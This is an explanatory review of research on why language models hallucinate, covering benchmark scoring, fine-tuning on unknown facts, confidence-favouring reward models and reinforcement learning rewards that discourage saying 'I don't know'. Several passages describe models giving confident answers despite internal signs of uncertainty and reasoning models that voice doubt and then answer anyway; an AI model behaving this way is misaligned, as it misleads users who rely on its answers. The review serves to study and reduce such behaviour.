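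The review shows that prominent benchmarks seldom reward abstention, but the ten it covers are not equally relevant to factual hallucination. One IFEval task is to summarize a Wikipedia page in at least 300 words without commas, which gives a model little reason to abstain. Failing to fix a software bug is also a different kind of error from inventing a birthday. The pressure to guess at facts would come mostly from exams such as MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The review's sample is also small. The full HELM collection has hundreds of tests, and some allow "I don't know".

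### Two OpenAI models on the same questions

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues ran it on two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini. They first gave the questions alone, then repeated the test with an open rubric, which told the models that only right answers earn credit and that they should make their best guess. The last column rescores the first run with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

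| Model | Rubric | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | closed | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | closed | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | open, no penalty | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | – |
| o4-mini | open, no penalty | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | – |

o4-mini's accuracy on the closed rubric is 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Even a penalty of 0.1 per wrong answer would reverse the order, with GPT-5-mini scoring 13.9 and o4-mini 12.9. At a penalty of 1, both would score below 0, which is what a program that always abstained would get, because even GPT-5-mini was wrong on 57% of the questions it attempted.

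The open rubric also reverses the accuracy ranking. When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini beat o4-mini by 1.6 points, a small but statistically significant difference. Its earlier deficit therefore came from abstaining rather than from a lack of knowledge.

The same figures suggest that GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When it answered nearly everything, its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the rubric. This comparison assumes that its answers to the questions it answered in both runs changed little.

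Kalai and colleagues took the figures in their preprint from OpenAI's GPT-5 report. OpenAI's announcement of the preprint shows the same pattern with somewhat different numbers: the newer model answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, while o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly.

### Which scoring favours a more cautious method?

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested how the choice of score would affect a developer considering a method for reducing hallucinations. They used SimpleQA again, with four leading models of the time. The method was a consistency check, in which a model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer, and otherwise "I don't know".

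Each cell below gives the average score per question without the check, then with it.

| Model | Closed, no penalty | Closed, penalty 1 | Open, no penalty | Open, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
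| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for all four models. The difference between the first two columns is the share of questions answered wrongly, which for GPT-5 fell from 44% to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check because it lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 7 percentage points, even though it removed two-thirds of the model's errors.

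Under an open rubric the check improves every score. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage its adoption, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. The second column shows that a penalty already favours the check for all four models even when they don't know about it. The method also differs in the third column, where the instructions rule out abstaining, so the model picks the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points there come from a second try, so they aren't evidence about abstention.

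Stating the penalty has an effect even without any check. Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.18 once the prompt explained that errors would lose a point. Claude Opus 4.5 responded most to being told to guess. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so a good part of its low accuracy on the closed rubric came from abstaining.

The researchers also tried penalties of 3 and 9. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores at both penalties and would have done better by abstaining on every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The models were therefore overconfident, and a better scoring rule alone cannot correct that.

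The experiment also has practical limits. Kalai and colleagues used each model's default settings and did not adjust for cost. The check needs three calls to the model, while a plain answer needs one.

### Stating the rewards in a prompt

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied whether stating rewards in the prompt can make existing models more careful without retraining. The prompt asks the model how confident it is in its answer, states the reward for each outcome, and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. In the main experiment, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4. If p is the model's confidence that its answer is right, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, which means a confidence above 70%.

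A model can lower its share of wrong answers by abstaining at random, so Zong and colleagues added a second stage in which the model had to give its best guess on every question it had declined to answer. This showed how many of the withheld answers would have been wrong.

On PopQA, a test with many questions about obscure subjects, GPT-5-mini without special instructions answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the I-CALM prompt, it answered 56% of them, and 36% of those answers were wrong. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and kept 81% of those that were right.

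Simpler methods also worked for GPT-5-mini. When Zong and colleagues ranked its answers by stated confidence and kept the same number of the most confident ones, only 32% were wrong. Simply telling it to say "I don't know" when uncertain lowered the figure to 22%, but it then answered just 29% of the questions and withheld more than half of its right answers. The same instruction made a small Llama model abstain on nearly every question.

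Zong and colleagues scored each method by the share of wrong answers a model withheld minus the share of right answers it withheld. Averaged over three models, I-CALM scored 28.7% higher than ranking by confidence. In further tests, the announced reward for abstaining influenced the models more than either of the other two parts of the prompt.

GPT-5-mini still did not follow the announced payoffs well. The published figures imply that it earned about 0.34 points per question with the I-CALM prompt, less than the 0.40 it would have earned by always abstaining and the roughly 0.45 it earned with the plain instruction. Its score was low because only 64.5% of its answers were right, below the 70% needed to make answering worthwhile. Stated rewards can therefore greatly change how often a model abstains and still leave it overconfident.

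### Scores and hallucination rates in late 2026

AA-Omniscience, the factual benchmark from Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers in its main score, which is right answers minus wrong ones as a percentage of all questions. A right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. Jackson and colleagues tell the models that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not by how much, so they disclose only part of the scoring rule.

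In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that refused every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and suggest that a future version could halve the penalty, which would raise the score of a model that answers everything and gets half of it right from 0 to 25. Halving the penalty would also lower the threshold for answering, so that any answer with more than a one-in-three chance of being right would be worth giving.

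In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of its test, dropping questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 is first on the current results page, with a net score of 67 (79% right minus about 12% wrong). Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, which measure how many of the questions a model fails to answer correctly are given wrong answers. Their rate is 4%, compared with about 57% for Fable 5.2, so they give wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions.

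In an earlier copy of the Artificial Analysis results page, which used the older questions, the lowest rate was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20. Because the questions changed, the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but Google's figures show that a developer can now build a model that rarely answers when it doesn't have the right answer.

Which model is better depends on how harmful an error is. Fable 5.2 leads at a penalty of 1 because it answers so many questions correctly. At a penalty of 9, its score would be 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, and a user for whom errors do that much harm would be better off with no answers than with all of the model's answers.

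A fixed penalty can also hide a change in behaviour. In a September 2026 review that used the older questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. The hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly, rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Across all questions, the shares of right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 percentage points, so the two models had the same net score. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5 would have scored higher.

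The company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, does not use the net score. It gives a 10% weight to accuracy and a 5% weight to avoiding hallucinations, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* measures as 1 minus the hallucination rate. With these weights, an extra right answer can lower a model's score. Suppose Fable 5.2 answers 79 of 100 questions correctly and 12 wrongly, and abstains on 9. If it instead answered one of those 9 correctly, its accuracy would rise to 80%. But its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, because its 12 errors would be a share of the 20 questions it didn't get right instead of 21. The two measures' combined contribution to its index score would fall from 10.04 points to 10.00.

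The effect is tiny, but it shows that adding a hallucination measure to a leaderboard does not guarantee sensible incentives. Another 10% of the index comes from a version of Humanity's Last Exam that gives no credit for abstaining.

### Do the benchmarks cause the guessing?

The proof shows what maximises accuracy, and the consistency-check experiment shows which version of a system a developer would choose on accuracy alone. Neither shows that developers do choose this way, or that their choices explain why current models guess. In OpenAI's announcement, Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They propose an indirect influence, in which developers who repeatedly use evaluations to choose between versions of a model would tend to keep those that guess. The reward used in training may differ from the benchmark score, and could encourage or discourage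 guessing independently.

Some evidence supports the first step. Google and OpenAI publish results on several of the ten benchmarks when they release models, so they evidently care about the scores. But companies also release models that abstain even when this lowers their accuracy. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA and scored below an older model as a result, and Google's Gemini 4 models almost never guess on AA-Omniscience. These companies face the same public leaderboards as their competitors, so the large differences between models must come partly from other decisions.

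A direct test would develop two assistants from the same pretrained model, with the same data and budget. Researchers would choose between versions of the first by accuracy and between versions of the second by a score that penalises errors. They could then compare how often the two assistants invent facts in ordinary conversations. The experiments by Kalai and colleagues changed prompts and procedures but did not train any models.

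Better benchmarks might also fail to improve everyday answers. People who ask an assistant a question rarely state a penalty for errors, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model could learn to follow the penalty stated in an open rubric and still guess when a prompt states none. To be useful, it would have to work out the stakes from the context. A wrong guess at an acronym usually does little harm, but an invented capacity limit for a lift could be dangerous, especially if it is too high.

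Some users also want a guess, as long as the model says it is guessing. The scoring in these experiments has only three categories (right, wrong and abstained), so it cannot give proper credit for "I would guess 1931, but check it". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Three of the four researchers have ties to OpenAI, and their explanation puts part of the responsibility for hallucination on benchmark designers, although companies such as OpenAI decide how much weight to give the scores. The ties do not affect the proof, and anyone can rerun the SimpleQA experiments with the published code, but the ties are a reason to want independent evidence for the causal claim. Jackson and colleagues, who do not work for a model developer, accept the claim and give it as a reason for penalising errors in AA-Omniscience, but they did not test it.

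Their results do show that changing the instructions at test time is not enough. GPT-5, for example, seldom abstained despite the benchmark's instructions. If it had been guessing only in response to expected right-or-wrong scoring, those instructions should have stopped it. Either one sentence in a prompt could not override a habit of answering that GPT-5 had learned in training, or GPT-5 could not identify which of its answers were likely to be wrong.

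## How do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning teach a model to answer anyway?

If GPT-5 guesses out of habit, the habit most likely comes from post-training. Researchers have trained models to test each main part of post-training (example answers, reward models and automatic checks), so the evidence is more direct than for benchmarks.

### Example answers with facts the model lacks

The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning may contain facts that the model does not know. Suppose the question in one example is "Where is Benedict?" and the answer is "Hubbard County". If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the example trains it to recall what it knows. Otherwise, the example trains it to produce a place name for which it has no basis. Several researchers, including John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, have conjectured that such examples teach a model to make things up.

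Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. To find out which facts the model already knew, they first asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time taking its most probable answer and 16 random samples. If all 170 answers were wrong, they classed the fact as unknown. The question about Benedict was in this group, with answers that included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas. About 36% of the questions in their collection, which came from the database Wikidata, were unknown.

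They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had picked up few of them, and they had done little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it did worse on new questions the more of them there were. A linear formula fitted the results well:

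accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same ratio for unknown examples. The formula predicts about 44% accuracy after a model has fully learned a set of known examples, and about 29% after it has fully learned a set of unknown ones.

The model also lost facts it had known well. When every training example was unknown, its accuracy on the questions it had previously answered most reliably was 96% at the early stopping point and 56% after 50 passes. There was a weaker harm on types of question that were absent from the training set. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned, more generally, to give answers that its own knowledge did not support.

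Changing the training labels largely prevented these errors. After 50 passes over a training set in which it already knew half the answers, the model answered every test question and got 39% right and 61% wrong. When the answers it didn't know were replaced with "I don't know" in the training set, it got 34% right and 21% wrong, and abstained on 44%.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed a more exact mechanism in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. A model that cannot connect unfamiliar questions to their answers can still reduce its training loss by learning one pattern of response that suits all of them on average. The researchers called this an intelligent "blind guess" and predicted that the model would fall back on it whenever a later question was unfamiliar.

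Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, on four-choice exam questions. In the first copy's training set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly across A, B, C and D. In the second's, they were always B or C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached 50% each for B and C.

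Kang and colleagues used trivia questions to test how training changes a model's responses to unfamiliar questions. A model trained on true answers to every question gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar training questions abstained more instead. A third model, trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels assigned at random, abstained about as often on questions it could answer as on those it couldn't. The abstentions in the training examples therefore have to match the gaps in the particular model's knowledge.

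### A habit of answering, or lost knowledge?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the 2024 result on newer models but doubt that a habit of answering is the main cause. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, accuracy on such questions reached 93% as the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new facts, but stayed level when those facts were left out of the training.

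Learning new facts harms a model more when the names in them resemble real ones, which suggests that the harm doesn't come from a general habit of unsupported answering. Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets completely. Training on a million name-like places lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the identifiers lowered it by at most 4 points at any scale. With 10,000 facts, partly scrambled names fell in between, and the losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points in order of increasing similarity to real city names.

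The researchers explain this by interference. They treat the model's factual memory as a store in which a vector, or list of numbers, represents each subject. To a first approximation, learning a new fact changes the scores of the possible answers for an old subject by

change in score = learning rate × answer term × overlap of the two subjects' vectors

The answer term is largest for the newly learned answer. The vector for "Bergadena" is close to the one for "Milan", so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece. A random identifier's vector overlaps little with Milan's, so learning that the identifier is in Greece has little effect on the answer for Milan.

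This is good evidence that much of the damage to existing knowledge is forgetting. But the experiment counts only questions the model used to get right, so it provides little evidence about questions the model could never answer. Interference does not explain why the models in the multiple-choice experiment defaulted to B and C, or why their abstentions depended on the labels given to unfamiliar examples. The invented facts were also all about which country a place is in, so the experiment does not explain why the harm in the 2024 study spread to other types of question.

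The two effects need different remedies. Kaplan and colleagues reduced forgetting with self-distillation, which penalises the model during fine-tuning for departing from the outputs of an earlier copy of itself. Forgetting fell from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Self-distillation preserves old answers but does not teach the model to abstain on questions that neither copy can answer.

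### Learning from a larger model's answers

Many developers of small models fine-tune them on text written by larger ones, which is cheap and improves their style. It also makes a mismatch likely between the knowledge in the training text and what the small model knows. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, measured the effect using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's first LLaMA model. Each version answered a set of trivia questions. The researchers kept the right answers as training labels and replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the smaller version on either its own labels or the larger version's.

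The table gives averages over one to five passes through the data, calculated from their counts on 17,524 test questions.

| Source of the labels | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 7-billion model itself | 40.2% | 4.0% | 55.8% | 9% |
| The 13-billion model | 44.7% | 8.5% | 46.8% | 16% |

Wee and Baghdadi report that the larger model's labels raised the number of wrong answers by 125% on average and the number of right ones by 11%. The percentages differ so much because wrong answers started from a much lower base. The model gained about 790 of each. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, the two versions would have about the same score.

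The larger model also knew more, so its labels contained fewer abstentions. The experiment therefore does not show whether the small model guessed more because the labels went beyond its knowledge or because it saw "I don't know" less often. It also covers only one pair of models from 2023.

### Reward models that favour confidence

In preference training, a reward model R learns to score the answer that people preferred above the one they rejected, by minimising

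−log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. If R adds a bonus for confidence whether or not an answer is right, the assistant can earn that bonus on every question, including those it cannot answer.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour answers that express high confidence. They took prompts that each had a better and a worse answer, and added a confidence score to the end of each answer. When the same answer appeared with a high score (7 to 10) and with a low one (0 to 3), the reward models consistently preferred the version with the high confidence score, even for the worse answers. When the better answer had the low score and the worse answer the high one, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without scores.

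The researchers then tested whether an assistant picks up this preference. They trained Llama3-8B in two separate runs on the same prompts, some of which asked it to state its confidence. One run used an ordinary reward model. The other used a corrected version, further trained to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. They measured the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

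On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the calibration error was 22% with the ordinary reward model and 12% with the corrected one. Accuracy was about 77% with both. When the model answered without writing out its reasoning, the corrected version had the lower calibration error on all six tests, though by only 2 points on an object-counting test. Because the runs differed only in the reward model, the ordinary reward model's preference must have caused part of the overconfidence.

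The evidence that ordinary preference training makes calibration worse is less consistent. Leng and colleagues say that it does, but in their results for Llama3-8B with direct answers, preference training reduced the calibration error on four of the six tests. The prompts in those runs didn't ask for a confidence score, so the assistant had little opportunity to earn the bonus. Leng and colleagues also measured stated confidence rather than abstention. A reward model that gives low scores to low confidence would probably also give low scores to "I don't know", but they did not test this.

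### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

When software checks the answers, it can give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. As with benchmark scores, guessing then raises the expected score whenever p, the chance of being right, is above zero. But training also uses the score to change the model's parameters.

Suppose a model writes 16 responses to one question, abstaining in eight and guessing in eight, and one guess is right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and any other response earns 0, the average reward is 1/16. GRPO, a common training method, makes a response more or less probable according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. The right guess is 15/16 above the average, and the other 15 responses are each 1/16 below it. The eight guesses therefore average 1/16 above and the eight abstentions 1/16 below, so training shifts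 the model towards guessing.

If none of the guesses is right, all the rewards are zero and the model does not change. Training therefore makes an abstention less likely whenever another response in its group is right, and never makes it more likely. If the model abstains with probability a and its guesses are right with probability p, its expected reward is (1 − a)p, which increases as a falls.

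Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that four small models abstained less often after reinforcement finetuning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They tested the models on problems that have no definite answer and instructed them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. On one set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models abstained on 1% or fewer after training.

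In one test problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the model has to find the erased number. The researchers had removed the information about where the integers start, so there are many possible answers. A model with standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. Each cell shows the result after standard training, then the result after training on this mixture.

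| Model | Abstained on unanswerable word problems | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |

Three of the models learned to abstain with a modest drop in accuracy. The smallest lost 10 points on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, and barely learned to abstain. It needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems.

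The researchers also report that the habit carried over to factual questions such as where all aliens live, on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 99% of the time. Those questions were all unanswerable, and the accuracy tests covered only mathematics. A model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%, so the result does not show that the model could tell answerable factual questions from unanswerable ones.

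This reward also does little to encourage abstaining when a question has an answer the model doesn't know, because "I don't know" still earns nothing on those questions. If a model could not tell which problems were unanswerable, it would average 0.1 points by abstaining and 0.9p by answering, where p is its chance of getting an answerable problem right. Answering would therefore score higher whenever p exceeded 11%.

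*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of questions that a model should not answer outright, with more than 35,000 drawn from 20 datasets. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg without stating the dog's weight. The researchers compared two models trained to write out long reasoning with the ordinary models that developers had built them from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less often on average, even on mathematics and science questions. Letting them reason for longer improved their accuracy but generally made them abstain even less.

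The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty while working through a problem and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that such models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but fail to act on them.

The 24% figure doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers made both reasoning models by supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning. Tülu 3, an open model, allows a better test because its developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that its last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, reduced abstention. Their grading model agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between stages are uncertain.

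### What happens when the reward changes

If the reward causes guessing, changing only the reward should change how much a model guesses. Kang and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2024. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained on them when abstaining scored 0.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison on a larger scale. The binary reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, which under GRPO has the same effect as rewards of 1 and 0. The ternary reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In the example with 16 responses, the ternary reward puts the eight abstentions 6/16 above the group average and the guesses, on average, 6/16 below it. Training therefore shifts the model towards abstaining.

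The table shows the percentages of all questions that the models answered right and wrong, averaged over four factual benchmarks. The models abstained on the rest. In half of the tests, the models also received retrieved documents that might contain the answer.

| Model | Documents | No further training | Supervised fine-tuning | Binary reward | Ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 22.7 right, 61.4 wrong | 21.3 right, 78.7 wrong | 28.6 right, 70.6 wrong | 18.6 right, 12.9 wrong |
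| Llama 3.1-8B | no | 32.1 right, 53.1 wrong | 24.8 right, 75.2 wrong | 36.7 right, 63.3 wrong | 31.0 right, 20.5 wrong |
| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | 38.6 right, 46.5 wrong | 40.9 right, 59.1 wrong | 47.9 right, 50.1 wrong | 37.6 right, 14.6 wrong |
| Llama 3.1-8B | yes | 37.7 right, 54.1 wrong | 41.1 right, 58.9 wrong | 52.2 right, 47.7 wrong | 44.4 right, 18.8 wrong |

Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers eliminated abstention in all four settings and lowered accuracy in those without documents. The methods in the last two columns differ only in how they treat abstention. The ternary reward lowered the error rate by 29 to 58 points and accuracy by 6 to 10 points. This is the strongest evidence in this section that the reward itself causes guessing.

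In an early phase of the work reported in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test. They compared the 1/0 reward with one that gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong answer and 0 for an abstention, so that answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. They scored the models trained with each reward by the second rule, with t at 60% and 80%. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B averaged −0.13 points per question after training with the 1/0 reward and +0.03 after training with the second reward.

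Models trained with the penalty also scored higher in the other five combinations of model and test. This is unsurprising, since they were trained on the same rule the researchers used to score them. But in five of the six combinations, even these models scored below zero, the score for always abstaining.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstention in small steps. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention r, so answering has the higher expected reward when p, the probability of being right, is greater than (1 + r)/2. The models answered four-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option.

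| Reward for abstaining (r) | Answering pays above | Granite-3.3-2B: right, wrong, abstained | Qwen-3-4B: right, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49%, 51%, 0% | 61%, 39%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46%, 46%, 7% | 60%, 33%, 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15%, 6%, 78% | 56%, 27%, 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48%, 10%, 41% |

The models' behaviour closely matches the arithmetic. Picking one of four options at random succeeds 25% of the time, so at r = −0.5 a model never gains by abstaining, and neither model abstained. At r = 0.3, answering earns more than abstaining only when accuracy is above 65%. Granite, which got 47% of the questions right before training, abstained on every question. Qwen started at 67% and still answered more than half.

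In this experiment, training Qwen to be more cautious at r = 0.3 reduced its errors by 17 percentage points but also reduced its right answers by 17 points, compared with the untrained model given the same five options. Jha and colleagues tested the trained models on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall trend is clear.

Rewarding abstention did not work when a model almost never abstained to begin with. Before this training, Granite abstained on 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning it never abstained, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model produces. The researchers first had to use supervised fine-tuning in which 30% of the answers, picked at random, were "I don't know". After this fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning, Granite got 35% of answers right and 26% wrong,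 compared with 46% and 54% before this training. A developer who has trained abstention out of a model may therefore be unable to restore it by changing the reward alone.

These tests of the reward all used models with at most 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Companies seldom publish the rewards they use, so outsiders can't tell how much of a commercial assistant's guessing comes from the reward.

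### Training the model or filtering its answers

A developer can also leave the guessing model as it is and withhold its doubtful answers. Terven and colleagues compared this approach with reinforcement learning in their main experiment, on Qwen3-14B. For their simplest filter, they ask the model whether its own answer is true, convert the reply into a probability that the answer is right, and show the answer only if that probability exceeds the threshold t. Their learned selector works the same way but takes the probability from a second copy of the model, trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong.

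The table gives averages for TriviaQA at thresholds of 65% and 85%. The reinforcement learning row shows the best of the four versions tried.

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79% | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning | 28% | 22% |
| Simple filter | 20% | 23% |
| Learned selector | 31% | 14.5% |

The selector answered more questions than the simple filter and got fewer of them wrong. It answered about 26% of all questions correctly and 4% incorrectly, while the original model answered 45% correctly and 34% incorrectly. By withholding answers, the selector cut wrong answers by 30 percentage points and right answers by 19.

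The comparison does not show that selection is better than reinforcement learning in general. The selector learned from 2,000 questions, while each reinforcement learning run used only 504. Results also varied so much between random starting points that the researchers could not rank their versions of reinforcement learning.

None of the methods passed a test on a second question set, NQ-Open. The selector answered only 9.5% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong, so it scored slightly below a program that always abstains. Part of the problem is that automatic grading rejects correct answers in unexpected wording. But when the researchers corrected a sample of the grades by hand, the selector still did not clearly beat always abstaining. It had been trained on trivia questions, and what it learned about when to accept an answer transferred only partly to NQ-Open.

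### When post-training reduces errors

Post-training can also make a model more accurate, sometimes by enough to reduce errors even though the model abstains less often. Each response is a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention, so the share of wrong answers falls if the share of right answers rises by more than the share of abstentions falls.

In Wei and colleagues' experiments, training with the binary reward increased errors in some cases and reduced them in others. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate fell by 15 percentage points but its rate of right answers rose by only 6, so its error rate rose by 9. With documents, Llama 3.1-8B's abstention rate fell by 8 points and its rate of right answers rose by more than 14, so its error rate fell by 6. The documents often contained the answer, and training could make the model better at finding it.

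Models also have room to improve in mathematics. In the experiment by Jha and colleagues, reinforcement learning alone raised Granite's accuracy on mathematics problems from 46% to 66%. Granite had almost never abstained on these problems before the training, so the additional correct answers replaced wrong ones, and its error rate fell from 54% to 34%.

Practice can improve a model's reasoning or reading, but it can't supply arbitrary facts that the model never learned, such as a stranger's birthday. Rewards that give no credit for abstaining are therefore most harmful on questions about such facts. They are also harmful on questions with no answer, where the model is wrong whenever it answers instead of abstaining.

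The effect of supervised fine-tuning on factual accuracy depends on the examples and on when training stops. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 82% of a set of factual questions correctly. The best accuracy at any point in their runs was 87%, but by the end of ordinary fine-tuning it was 79.5%. With self-distillation, the model finished at 85%, and a grading model rated its replies about as highly as those from ordinary fine-tuning.

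Post-training can also make a model abstain more often. After all its stages of post-training, Tülu 3 abstained more often on most types of question in AbstentionBench. The main exception was questions with missing context, such as the one about the dog's medicine. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers reversed some of the overall increase.

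## Does a model have internal signs that it does not know?

A model that guesses may have no knowledge boundary, meaning that nothing inside it separates the questions it can answer reliably from those it can't. Or it may have such a boundary and fail to act on it. In the first case developers would have to create a warning signal, while in the second they would only have to connect an existing one to the model's behaviour. Researchers who have looked inside models have found such signals, but the signals are imperfect and don't cover every sort of error.

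### Signals that the output does not show

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) was an early study of two estimates models made of their own knowledge. For P(True), a model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was correct. For P(IK), short for "I know", the model was trained to predict whether it could answer a question, without reference to any particular answer. Models did well at both. P(IK) also rose appropriately when the prompt contained a relevant document or a hint, but it was poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

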